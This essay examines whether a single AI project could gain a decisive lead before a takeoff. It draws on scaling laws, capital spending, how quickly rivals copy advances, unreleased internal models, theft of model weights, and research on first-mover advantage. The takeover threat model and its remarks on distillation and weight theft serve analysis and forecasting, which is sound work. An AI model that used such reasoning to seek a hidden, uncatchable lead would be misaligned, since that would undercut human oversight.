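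The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling, which also gives the premise some support. The decline suggests that some of the compute in earlier models made up for things researchers didn't yet know. If it continued for long enough, a small team could afford to train a model as good as GPT-4.

It would be much harder for that team to build it first, because everyone else can use the better methods too. If a small team has 2,000 chips and the leader has 200,000 of the same kind, the small team needs private methods 100 times as efficient as the leader's to match its effective compute. In small experiments, even the transformer's advantage over an LSTM was far less than 100-fold, so a new idea would have to work unusually well at small scale.

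The defense is hard to refute because it concerns an idea that nobody has had. Successes that used a lot of compute, however many there are, can't show that success with little compute was impossible. A mathematical proof that human-level ability requires some minimum amount of training would refute the defense, but no one has such a proof. Without one, the best evidence against the defense would be a long, well-organized search for low-compute methods that found none, especially if the searchers included AI systems better at research than people. If a team with a thousandth of the leaders' compute matched their best model without copying from it, that would be good evidence for the defense. Supporters should say roughly how much compute they think is enough and by when they expect someone to show it.

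The forecast needed a small team to reach the frontier first, and none did. Large and small projects both made serious attempts, though few of the small ones had as little money as the team Yudkowsky had in mind, and the leading models came from organizations with enormous budgets. The premise has *failed* so far on money and compute. It is *mixed* on headcount, because a company of fewer than 400 people built GPT-4, but the companies building its successors employ thousands. The claim that a small team could do it with ideas nobody has yet found remains *untriggered*. The desktop estimate gives little reason to believe that claim, because Yudkowsky had no numbers to support the estimate and it did not account for training.

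## How predictable gains from scale drew in well-funded rivals

In the classical forecasts, the winning project succeeds while richer organizations are looking elsewhere. Bostrom expected governments to take over a promising project, or steal from it, if they saw what was coming, but he gave no particular reason to think they would see it. With language models there was such a reason, because from 2020 published results showed how much a model improves when its developer trains it with more compute, and the relationship was regular enough to plan around. A rich latecomer no longer had to guess which idea would work, because it could buy more compute for a method that already did.

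### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's *loss*, which is the same quantity as the log-perplexity OpenAI disclosed in 2026. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, loss fell as a power of compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is training compute in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent.

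| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 1.49 | 22% |

GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days, which puts it between the first two rows. (The losses are for web text, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's later figures for code.)

Well-funded rivals invested in scale because the gains were so regular, even though each row costs ten times as much as the one above it and brings a slightly smaller reduction in loss. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's depth and width made little difference. Lower loss also came with useful abilities that nobody had specifically trained.

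The loss can't fall to zero, because text is never fully predictable. Later versions of the law therefore add a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an exponent of about 0.154 for how the part of the loss above its irreducible floor falls with compute, so ten times the compute removes roughly 30 percent of that part. No theory guarantees such curves, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between experiments.

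*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected Kaplan's recipe for using a larger compute budget. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan had recommended a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as much data; the new paper recommended increasing both 3.2-fold. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, clearly beat the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute. The correction especially helped newcomers. Incumbents had already paid for oversized models, while a new company could use the freely available result to train a better model for the same money, and that model would also be cheaper to run.

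### From a gamble to a purchase

An example with invented numbers shows why a published curve matters to an investor. Suppose a small team in 2008 asks for $100 million to build an AI based on a new theory. The investor thinks it has a 5 percent chance of working and would be worth $500 million if it did. The expected return is $25 million, so the investor declines.

Now suppose the team can first try its method on much smaller models for $1 million. If the loss falls along a smooth curve, the investor's estimate rises to 60 percent, and the expected return on the full project becomes $300 million. An investor who starts at 5 percent can expect such a result at most one time in twelve, but the trial is still worth paying for:

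(1/12) × ($300 million − $100 million) − $1 million ≈ $16 million

If the team then publishes its curve, the technical result becomes more predictable for other investors, who start at 60 percent without paying for any trials. Their profits become less predictable, because they may all enter at once and find that the finished model is worth less than $500 million when there are five others like it.

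With GPT-4, OpenAI gave the best public demonstration that gains from scale were predictable. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the full run began, they used the curve to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in a set of programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and method, citing competition as well as safety. Rivals therefore learned that the results of a very large run could be forecast from much smaller ones, though they had to work out the training method themselves.

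The scaling curve predicts a model's loss, not the revenue that investors care about. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once the loss drops below a threshold. The paper noted that developers can use loss and scaling laws together to estimate the cost of reaching a given performance, but warned that past trends may not hold for larger models. Someone paying for the next training run could predict its loss fairly well, but knew much less about what the model would be able to do or who would pay for it.

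### Who entered, and why

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, half a year before Kaplan's paper, so the published scaling law didn't start the investment. But most of the companies that now compete with OpenAI had not yet trained a large model when the paper came out.

| Developer | Entry | Early money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | founded early 2021 | $124 million (May 2021), $580 million (April 2022) |
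| Meta | OPT-175B, May 2022; LLaMA, February 2023 | the company's own revenue |
| xAI | founded March 2023 | $6 billion (May 2024) |
| Moonshot | founded March 2023 | over $1 billion (February 2024) |
| Mistral | founded April 2023 | €105 million (June 2023) |
| DeepSeek | founded July 2023 | undisclosed, from the hedge fund High-Flyer |

(The sums are those the companies announced or the press reported at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.)

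Anthropic is the clearest case of scaling results drawing in a rival. Four of the ten people who wrote Kaplan's paper, including Kaplan and Dario Amodei, were among its founders, and it had raised about $700 million before ChatGPT was released. But Jaan Tallinn, who led its first funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who led the second, also donated large sums for work on the dangers of AI, so the expected return was probably not their only motive.

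The effort behind DeepSeek began before its founding date, which makes it look like a latecomer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that the direction had been clear since GPT-3 in 2020 and that it required a great deal of compute. High-Flyer was already building a large cluster of AI chips in 2021, though he said most people couldn't understand why at the time.

The evidence suggests that Elon Musk started xAI in response to ChatGPT, although scaling explains how he expected to catch up. In April 2023 he presented his plan, under the name TruthGPT, as an alternative to ChatGPT, and complained that OpenAI was training its chatbot to be politically correct.

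Neither scaling laws nor ChatGPT explains all of Meta's early hardware purchases. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, months before ChatGPT came out, and began training LLaMA at about the time of ChatGPT's release. But Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had ordered many of the company's chips in 2022 to recommend short videos, after TikTok caught Meta unprepared, and had doubled the order in case another need arose.

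At Mistral and Moonshot, the effect of predictable scaling is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT's success. Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's three founders, had been a lead author of Hoffmann's paper, and the other two had worked on LLaMA. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked on large language models since before GPT-3. They all knew about scaling long before they started their companies. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's success let them raise so much so quickly. Mistral closed its first round within weeks of its founding and without a product.

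In the six cases, scaling results mostly explain who had the skills or chips to enter, and ChatGPT explains much of the funding. Investment in existing laboratories also jumped. Microsoft reportedly committed another $10 billion to OpenAI in January 2023, and Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion that September.

### What reinforcement learning changed

By 2024, it was getting harder to improve models by training larger ones on more text. Fast Company's *How OpenAI’s Jerry Tworek found a new way forward* reports that new training text was scarce and further scaling was very expensive, which led OpenAI to the reasoning model o1. Reinforcement learning then became a second major use of compute, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on it for o3 as for o1.

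The returns follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of chip time and found that the share of problems a model solves approaches a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling that share approaches as compute grows, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, its ceiling is 61 percent, and B is 1. It solves 40 percent of the problems at C_mid, 47 percent with twice as much compute, and 53 percent with four times as much.

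A better method can raise the ceiling on performance. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. A company with a worse method would level off at a lower score even if it kept spending, so money is a weaker substitute for know-how here than it was in pretraining. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, published the full recipe, so in this case the know-how was public.

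The forecasts also cover a shorter range. Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of a 100,000-hour run from its first 50,000 hours, extrapolating by a factor of two, whereas the forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of 10,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that predictions in mathematics are highly reliable up to twice the compute, but that they vary more in coding and planning, where training is noisy. It also argues that most training runs stop long before a ceiling becomes visible, and that a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same gain, fits them well. An investor in 2026 could therefore forecast the gain from the next increase in compute, but not as far ahead as with pretraining.

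OpenAI's pretraining results have since given investors a new signal. In the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributes its steep drop in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He acknowledges that publishing the figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he disclosed no compute figures, so they can't calculate what it would cost to match its progress.

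### Capital spending in 2026

The four largest buyers of AI hardware are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The first three rent much of their hardware to cloud customers, while Meta buys mainly for its own models and social media services.

| Company | Spent, January to September 2026 | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
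| Alphabet (Google) | $132 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $106 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $496.7 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The spending plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*, and the amounts spent come from the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. The four companies spent $257.4 billion in the same nine months of 2025. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in all of 2024, so the 2026 total should be nearly three times as large. Much of the money goes to serving cloud customers, and only part to training new models.

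Spending at this rate is using up nearly all the cash these businesses generate, which came to $498 billion over the nine months. When they reported their third-quarter results, their combined market value fell by $900 billion in a day. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that only Microsoft still had positive cash flow after its investments, and that investors were comparing returns with the cost of capital for the first time since ChatGPT's release.

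Companies still plan to spend more in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the biggest data-center owners will spend up to $1.16 trillion. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $278 billion, up from $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

### Whether rising costs are thinning the field

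Under the same scaling law, further progress could eventually become too expensive for most rivals. If each equal improvement costs ten times as much as the last, many organizations can pay for the first few, but hardly any can pay for the next. Anthropic made this argument to investors in a 2023 pitch document that TechCrunch obtained. It proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on its next model and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later rounds.

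Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article from late November, concludes that the frontier has become a "two-horse race". Besides the tie on the Epoch index, he cites annual revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and compute commitments of $895 billion and $750 billion respectively. Cloutier and colleagues had also described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" in August. Google, the obvious third candidate, was still releasing frontier models in November and had far more hardware than most rivals, although it trailed both leaders on the index in August.

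The strict version of the argument, that the richest developer wins, already fits the record poorly. Amazon had the largest budget of the four but was not among the eight developers near the top of the index in August. Meta spent $83 billion in nine months and ranked last among those eight. The two leaders own much less hardware than Amazon or Meta and rent most of what they use.

AI developers even rent computing from competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business, the maker of Grok, up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029. At full capacity that is about $3.1 billion a month, or 25 times Anthropic's first funding round. As long as chip owners would rather collect rent than deny computing to a rival, owning a lot of hardware won't by itself produce a lead.

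Renting computing power also carries risk. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that Anthropic would have to pay about 80 percent of its planned computing bill whether or not it used the machines. A bad year or two could force a company in that position out of the market, leaving fewer competitors for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its models.

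Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence against a narrow frontier. NDTV reports that within hours of its release in July 2026, K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute now estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues judge that K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

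Moonshot's annualized revenue was about $300 million in June, less than 0.5 percent of Anthropic's that summer. Its compute isn't public. If it had a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good software, it should have been about 11 months behind at the growth rates used earlier to estimate the value of a private insight. Epoch's scores put it a little over four months behind, so it must have had either more compute than that or a way to follow that needed less. It may have trained on the leaders' outputs. Mint reports that Anthropic attributes 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms, probably including other AI laboratories.

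Less than two days after the release, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers. It could build a model close to the frontier but couldn't serve everyone who wanted it. Only two or three companies now seem able to earn frontier-sized revenue, but more than that can still come within several months of the best model, and Anthropic's prediction of an uncatchable lead has so far not come true.

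Under Kaplan's scaling law, spending alone doesn't produce a runaway lead. A developer that outspends its rival ten to one every year keeps its models' loss 11 percent lower, and the difference stays at 11 percent unless the spending ratio grows. The ratio could grow if better models bring in enough revenue to pay for ever more compute, a cycle that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, describes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). But several companies are reinvesting in this way, and until 2026 outside investors were willing to fund those whose revenue fell short.

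### The overlooked project and the later lead

This history most undermines the classical premise that a project could work alone on the right approach while better-funded organizations failed to notice. By 2023, large companies and governments could see that scaling worked and roughly what it cost, and several could afford it. A project could still surprise them by succeeding with a quite different method, but it would now have well-funded competitors. This weakens the case that one project could gain a decisive lead by being far ahead before takeoff.

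A small lead could still grow during takeoff, because a scaling law describes what money buys with a given set of methods. If one company's AI systems found much better methods and the company kept them private, it would get better performance than its rivals for the same money. Rivals could once have made up the difference by spending more. A developer whose training run cost $5 million could match a tenfold gain in efficiency by raising $50 million. A company that already invests $200 billion a year would need $2 trillion a year, which nobody could raise. The spending that brought so many rivals close together has therefore left them less able to catch up by spending more if one of them finds something the others can't copy.

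## The premise that advances would stay secret

A project has to keep its advances secret for a year or more if it hopes to be far ahead before takeoff, but only until its takeoff ends if it starts nearly level with its rivals.

Rivals may be unable to copy an advance because they don't know the project exists, because they know about it but can't learn its methods, or because their own systems are too different to use the advance even if everyone knows about it. Incompatibility of this last kind protects a lead just as secrecy does, and Yudkowsky relied on it in 2008. A project can have one kind of protection without the others. For two years, people in the field knew about Sutskever's company, SSI, but not what method it was working on.

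### Whether rivals know the project exists

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI project in a basement would have taken everyone by surprise. The companies that now lead AI development buy chips by the hundred thousand and announce their funding rounds, so rivals can hardly overlook them. Even their unreleased models haven't stayed secret for long.

In March 2026 the press found out about Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the company announced it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), a default setting in Anthropic's content management system had made uploaded files public, which exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. Among them were drafts of a blog post in which Anthropic said it had finished training the model and called it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The article also reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining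 an unreleased model codenamed Spud.

Mythos leaked because a company left a setting on its default, not because anyone took a bribe. A company run by AI systems could make the same mistake, so Bostrom's point that a rival can't bribe an AI doesn't rule out this kind of leak.

Companies disclose some internal models by choice. Anthropic described one, Model 2, in an August 2026 risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release it. The Indian Express lists two more, Model 3 and Model 4, from METR's November report on Anthropic. Model 4 finished training in September or October, so outsiders knew about it within roughly two months.

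A record of known projects can't include one that hid successfully. The British government's work on public-key cryptography stayed secret until 1997, so a count of the field's secrets before then would have missed it. Some government may be running a secret AI project today, although it would have trouble hiding a data center large enough to compete. This part of the premise has *failed* for the companies at the frontier, but it is *untriggered* for a hidden project that needs little hardware, because nobody is known to have built a competitive system that way.

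### Whether improvements transfer between systems

Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 debate that the variety of AI designs was "a tremendous barrier to trading around cognitive content", meaning what a system has learned, as opposed to the design that lets it learn. He pointed out that nobody could buy a database of such content and plug it into a new chess program. If every project had its own incompatible design, other AIs could not use what one AI had learned, and a sudden rise in its ability would not spread to the others. He allowed that AIs built by the same programmers on the same architecture might be able to share what they had learned, with a fair amount of work.

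Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then converge. People find out what works, standards form around it, and those who keep to an unusual design end up on the margins. He expected AI designs to converge too, which would let improvements spread through the industry.

AI designs have converged, much as Hanson expected. Google's researchers introduced the transformer for translation, and developers now use it for speech, images and nearly all leading language models, so a better way of running transformers can help almost every developer. Competitors also share tools. OpenAI adopted PyTorch, a programming library from Facebook, as its standard in 2020, and kept using it after Facebook's parent company, Meta, became a direct rival.

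The knowledge inside a trained model is much harder to move, and a tiny network shows why. Let r(x) be a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network adds up two such units:

output = a₁ × r(w₁x) + a₂ × r(w₂x)

If w₁ and a₁ are 1 while w₂ and a₂ are −1, the network returns whatever number it receives. A second network with its units in the opposite order (w₁ and a₁ are −1, w₂ and a₂ are 1) does the same. But averaging the two sets of parameters gives all zeros, so the combined network returns zero for any input. Large models that start training from different random numbers also end up with different arrangements, across billions of parameters.

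Averaging works for models that share a starting point and the early part of their training, such as two adapted versions of one open-weight model. Researchers can also train a connector that lets a language model use the output of an image network. They can connect two separately trained language models too, but few developers do, partly because both models have learned from much the same text, so connecting them adds little. If only one model had learned some fact, developers would usually have it write about the fact and train the other model on that text.

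Yudkowsky was largely right about trained knowledge, including his exception for systems with a common origin. Developers still train many new models from scratch instead of reusing the parameters of old ones.

Keeping a model's parameters secret gives a leader little protection if a rival can train a similar network on similar text. Secrecy would matter more if a leading model learned mainly from experience that its owner kept private, such as years of its own research. The premise has held for trained knowledge but failed for designs, and so far the designs have been more useful to a company trying to catch up.

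### How quickly rivals have matched an advance

Rivals with compatible systems still have to learn what the leader did or discover it themselves. The table shows the time from an advance's first public showing to the first rival with similar ability.

| First showing | First rival of similar ability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 4, 2024 | 356 days |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 | 130 days |
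| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | GPT-5.5, on one cyber exercise, by May 2026 | a few weeks |

The 356 days between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus include the time a rival needed to raise money, get enough chips and train a model of that size, so they don't show how much delay OpenAI caused by withholding GPT-4's method. The length of the interval also depends on which dates are used. The figure of 352 days for GPT-4's time at the top of Epoch's index uses the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name, which is four days before its release. Google announced in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and stopping the count there would cut the interval to less than nine months. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, and starting the count then would lengthen the interval to about 18 months.

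The case of o1-preview is a better test of whether a method can stay secret. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, so rivals could not read or train on the full text. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview came out, released R1 after 130 days, and published its method. DeepSeek may have started well before it saw o1-preview, in which case the work took longer than these intervals suggest. Although DeepSeek had matched the method, it had not caught up with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI first announced o3, the successor to o1, on December 20, a month before R1's release.

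The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 comes from a UK AI Security Institute test in which a model has to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 by copying Mythos in the few weeks after Anthropic announced it, because Spud, apparently the model released as GPT-5.5, had already finished pretraining by then. The result therefore shows that two companies reached similar ability at almost the same time, but not how well either one kept its methods secret.

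One model's lead over another can vary a lot by subject. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) compares the scores for Mythos Preview in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) with those of its rivals. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Mythos Preview scored 77.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7 percent. On graduate-level science questions, the two models scored 94.5 and 92.8 percent, respectively.

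The intervals get shorter from one row to the next, but they can't establish a trend. Each measures something different: general performance, the spread of a training method, and the result of one exercise. Even if they all measured the same thing, three chosen cases would be too few.

Advances reach rivals in several ways. Some are published, as the transformer and DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning models were. Staff also change companies. People who had worked on GPT-3 went to Anthropic, and people who had worked on LLaMA went to Mistral. Rivals can also train on a model's outputs, known as *distillation*, which passes on some of the model's ability without revealing how its developer produced it. According to the computer security blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement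 on tests of skills such as coding or hacking. Finally, rivals can discover the same advance independently, which is more likely when they share methods and data with the leader.

Publication has become less informative since 2023. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and training compute in its 2020 paper but left out both for GPT-4 in its 2023 report. Epoch AI's data from mid-2026 includes estimates of training compute for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but not for that year's leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

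Anthropic was just as careful with METR's report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. METR then submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to The Indian Express. The company had also denied a few of METR's data requests. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing what drives the faster progress "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

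McCandlish evidently believes that some other developers lack these methods. He may be wrong, since he can't see OpenAI's internal work, and Anthropic would have commercial reasons to redact the report even if he had doubts. Still, his statement is good evidence that a leading company has methods it considers valuable and its own.

The evidence that methods stay secret is mixed. Developers can hide how they built a model, but in the clearest case a rival took only about four months to find a method that worked about as well. That lead would be far too short for a project that needs to stay a year or more ahead, but long enough for one that expects a takeoff of a few weeks.

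### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also keep a finished model to itself. Competitors then cannot distill it by training their own models on its outputs, and comparing public models becomes an unreliable way to tell which company is ahead.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program to secure critical software, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses. Secrecy was not the main reason, since Anthropic published the model's scores. R&D World argues that a shortage of computing power probably contributed, and the leaked drafts had described the model as very expensive to run.

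In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which according to rud.is has the same parameters as the restricted Mythos 5 but broader filters. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that when a filter detects a cyber task, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The public therefore got a model with about the same general ability as Mythos Preview, but without its hacking ability.

The dates of these and other models give a rough idea of how long the best ones stay internal.

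| Model | Known to exist by | Public access to it or an equivalent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | about 7 months |
| o3 | December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | about 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | late March 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) | at least 2.5 months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | itself unreleased on November 5 | 3 to 4 months so far |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September or October 2026 | itself unreleased on November 5 | up to 2 months so far |

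Two to four months is a reasonable estimate of how long companies have recent models before the public has comparable ones. It could be too low, because companies have working versions before training ends, or too high for Model 2, because a public model may already have overtaken it. Companies were keeping models unreleased before ChatGPT's success. The Indian Express notes that the models in METR's report include one from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

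At 14 points a year, two to four months of progress adds about 2 to 5 points on Epoch's index. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, as METR found for Anthropic, the same period adds about 5 to 9 points.

Not every internal model is that far ahead. Model 2 was only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the index, which Zvi Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). But Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't work on its general skills, so the index makes it look weaker than it is. If he is right, a hidden lead could be largest in AI research, where it would do most to speed up the next model. The test may be noisy, though, since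 the newer Mythos 5 did worse on it than Mythos Preview.

Companies can also get more from the same model than their customers do, because a company with enough chips can run many more copies of it on a problem or let each copy work for longer. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom thezvi quotes, loosely put the difference in computing power at something "like 10,000x".

A hidden model increases a company's lead only if its rivals aren't hiding equally good ones:

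true gap = public gap + leader's unreleased gain − follower's unreleased gain

Suppose two companies have public models with equal scores, but the first has an internal model 6 points better than its public one and the second has one 4 points better. The first company then has a 2-point lead that the public scores don't show. If the second company had no better internal model, the gap would be 6 points. If its internal model were 8 points better than its public one, the second company would lead.

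The other large developers also have internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI's log-perplexity figures from November include an unreleased model that outperforms its public ones. Given this evidence and how quickly GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, OpenAI probably had something comparable to at least some of Anthropic's internal models.

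METR's November report covered only Anthropic, and OpenAI's figures measure something different from Anthropic's index, so this evidence doesn't show that the two companies were level. Counting the known internal models, either company could have been ahead by several points, which is more than the public difference between them in the summer of 2026. To hide a lead of a year or more this way, a company would need to hold back far more than any company on record has, while its rivals held back very little.

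### Theft of models and methods

A thief could end a hidden lead in a day by copying the model's parameters. The best-known incidents have involved less valuable material than that. In March 2023 someone posted the parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Earlier that year a hacker entered an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details about the company's technology, reportedly without reaching the systems that held its models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, and a jury later convicted him.

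None of these incidents is known to have given a rival the best model at the time. That is weak evidence that nobody has stolen one, because a company might not notice the theft or might choose not to announce it, and the thief would have reason to keep it secret.

A follower that stole the leader's parameters and had enough chips could run the leader's model at once, but would still have to work out how to build its successor. Stolen methods would let the follower build better models, but only after months of training, which would be too late to help if takeoff lasted only a few weeks.

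## First-mover advantage in the market and in capability

The first company to make an advance may keep its customers even if rivals copy its methods within months, and revenue from those customers can fund its next advance. Being early could therefore produce a lasting advantage.

A company can be first to sell a product or first to build a system with a new ability, and it can lose either lead. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first chatbot that very large numbers of people used. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months but took few of ChatGPT's users.

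### How often pioneers keep their markets

"First-Mover Advantages" (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews research on companies that enter a market first and identifies three main sources of advantage: a technological lead (from experience, patents or winning a research race), early control of scarce assets, and the cost to buyers of switching to a later brand. Late entrants have advantages too. They can benefit from the pioneer's spending without paying for it, wait until they know what works, enter when the technology changes, and exploit the pioneer's slowness to adapt.

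Much of the early evidence favored pioneers, but it came from databases that left out failed companies. One database relied on companies to describe themselves, and 52 percent called themselves pioneers. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead used historical records of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. For 36 of those categories, they compared the *market pioneer*, the first company to sell the product, with the *early leader*, the company with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

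| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

On average, early leaders entered a market 13 years after the pioneer, though the gap was five years in categories created after the Second World War. The median pioneer in those newer categories led for only five years. In mainframe computers, Remington Rand made the first sale in 1951, and IBM entered in 1953 and was dominant by 1955.

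Golder and Tellis chose some of their categories in ways that favored pioneers, so pioneers' true record may be worse. However, the comparison with early leaders favors the leaders, because a company counts as an early leader only if it is already doing well. The study also measured market share rather than profit, and a pioneer may have made good money before it failed.

ChatGPT is closer to an early leader than a pioneer, since companies were selling writing tools based on GPT-3 in 2021. That would give OpenAI roughly even odds of remaining the market leader for a long time. Later research suggests worse odds for AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, pioneers do better when the market and its technology change slowly. For example, European mobile operators that pioneered 2G service lost their advantages in market share and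 profit when 3G arrived.

### ChatGPT's audience

OpenAI announced in November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Its share of all chatbot use is harder to establish because estimates differ widely depending on whether they include mobile apps.

| Service | Browser visits, October 2025 | Browser visits, September 2026 | Web and app sessions, July to September 2026 |
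|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71.8% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Google Gemini | 13.6% | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude | 2.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |

Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports the browser figures, which are estimates by the analytics company Similarweb. The marketing agency Graphite used Similarweb's data to make the broader estimate in the last column. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT 61.35 billion web and app sessions in September, about ten times its 5.9 billion browser visits. If the two counts are comparable, about nine-tenths of ChatGPT's use is in its app, and the browser figures exclude nearly all of that app use.

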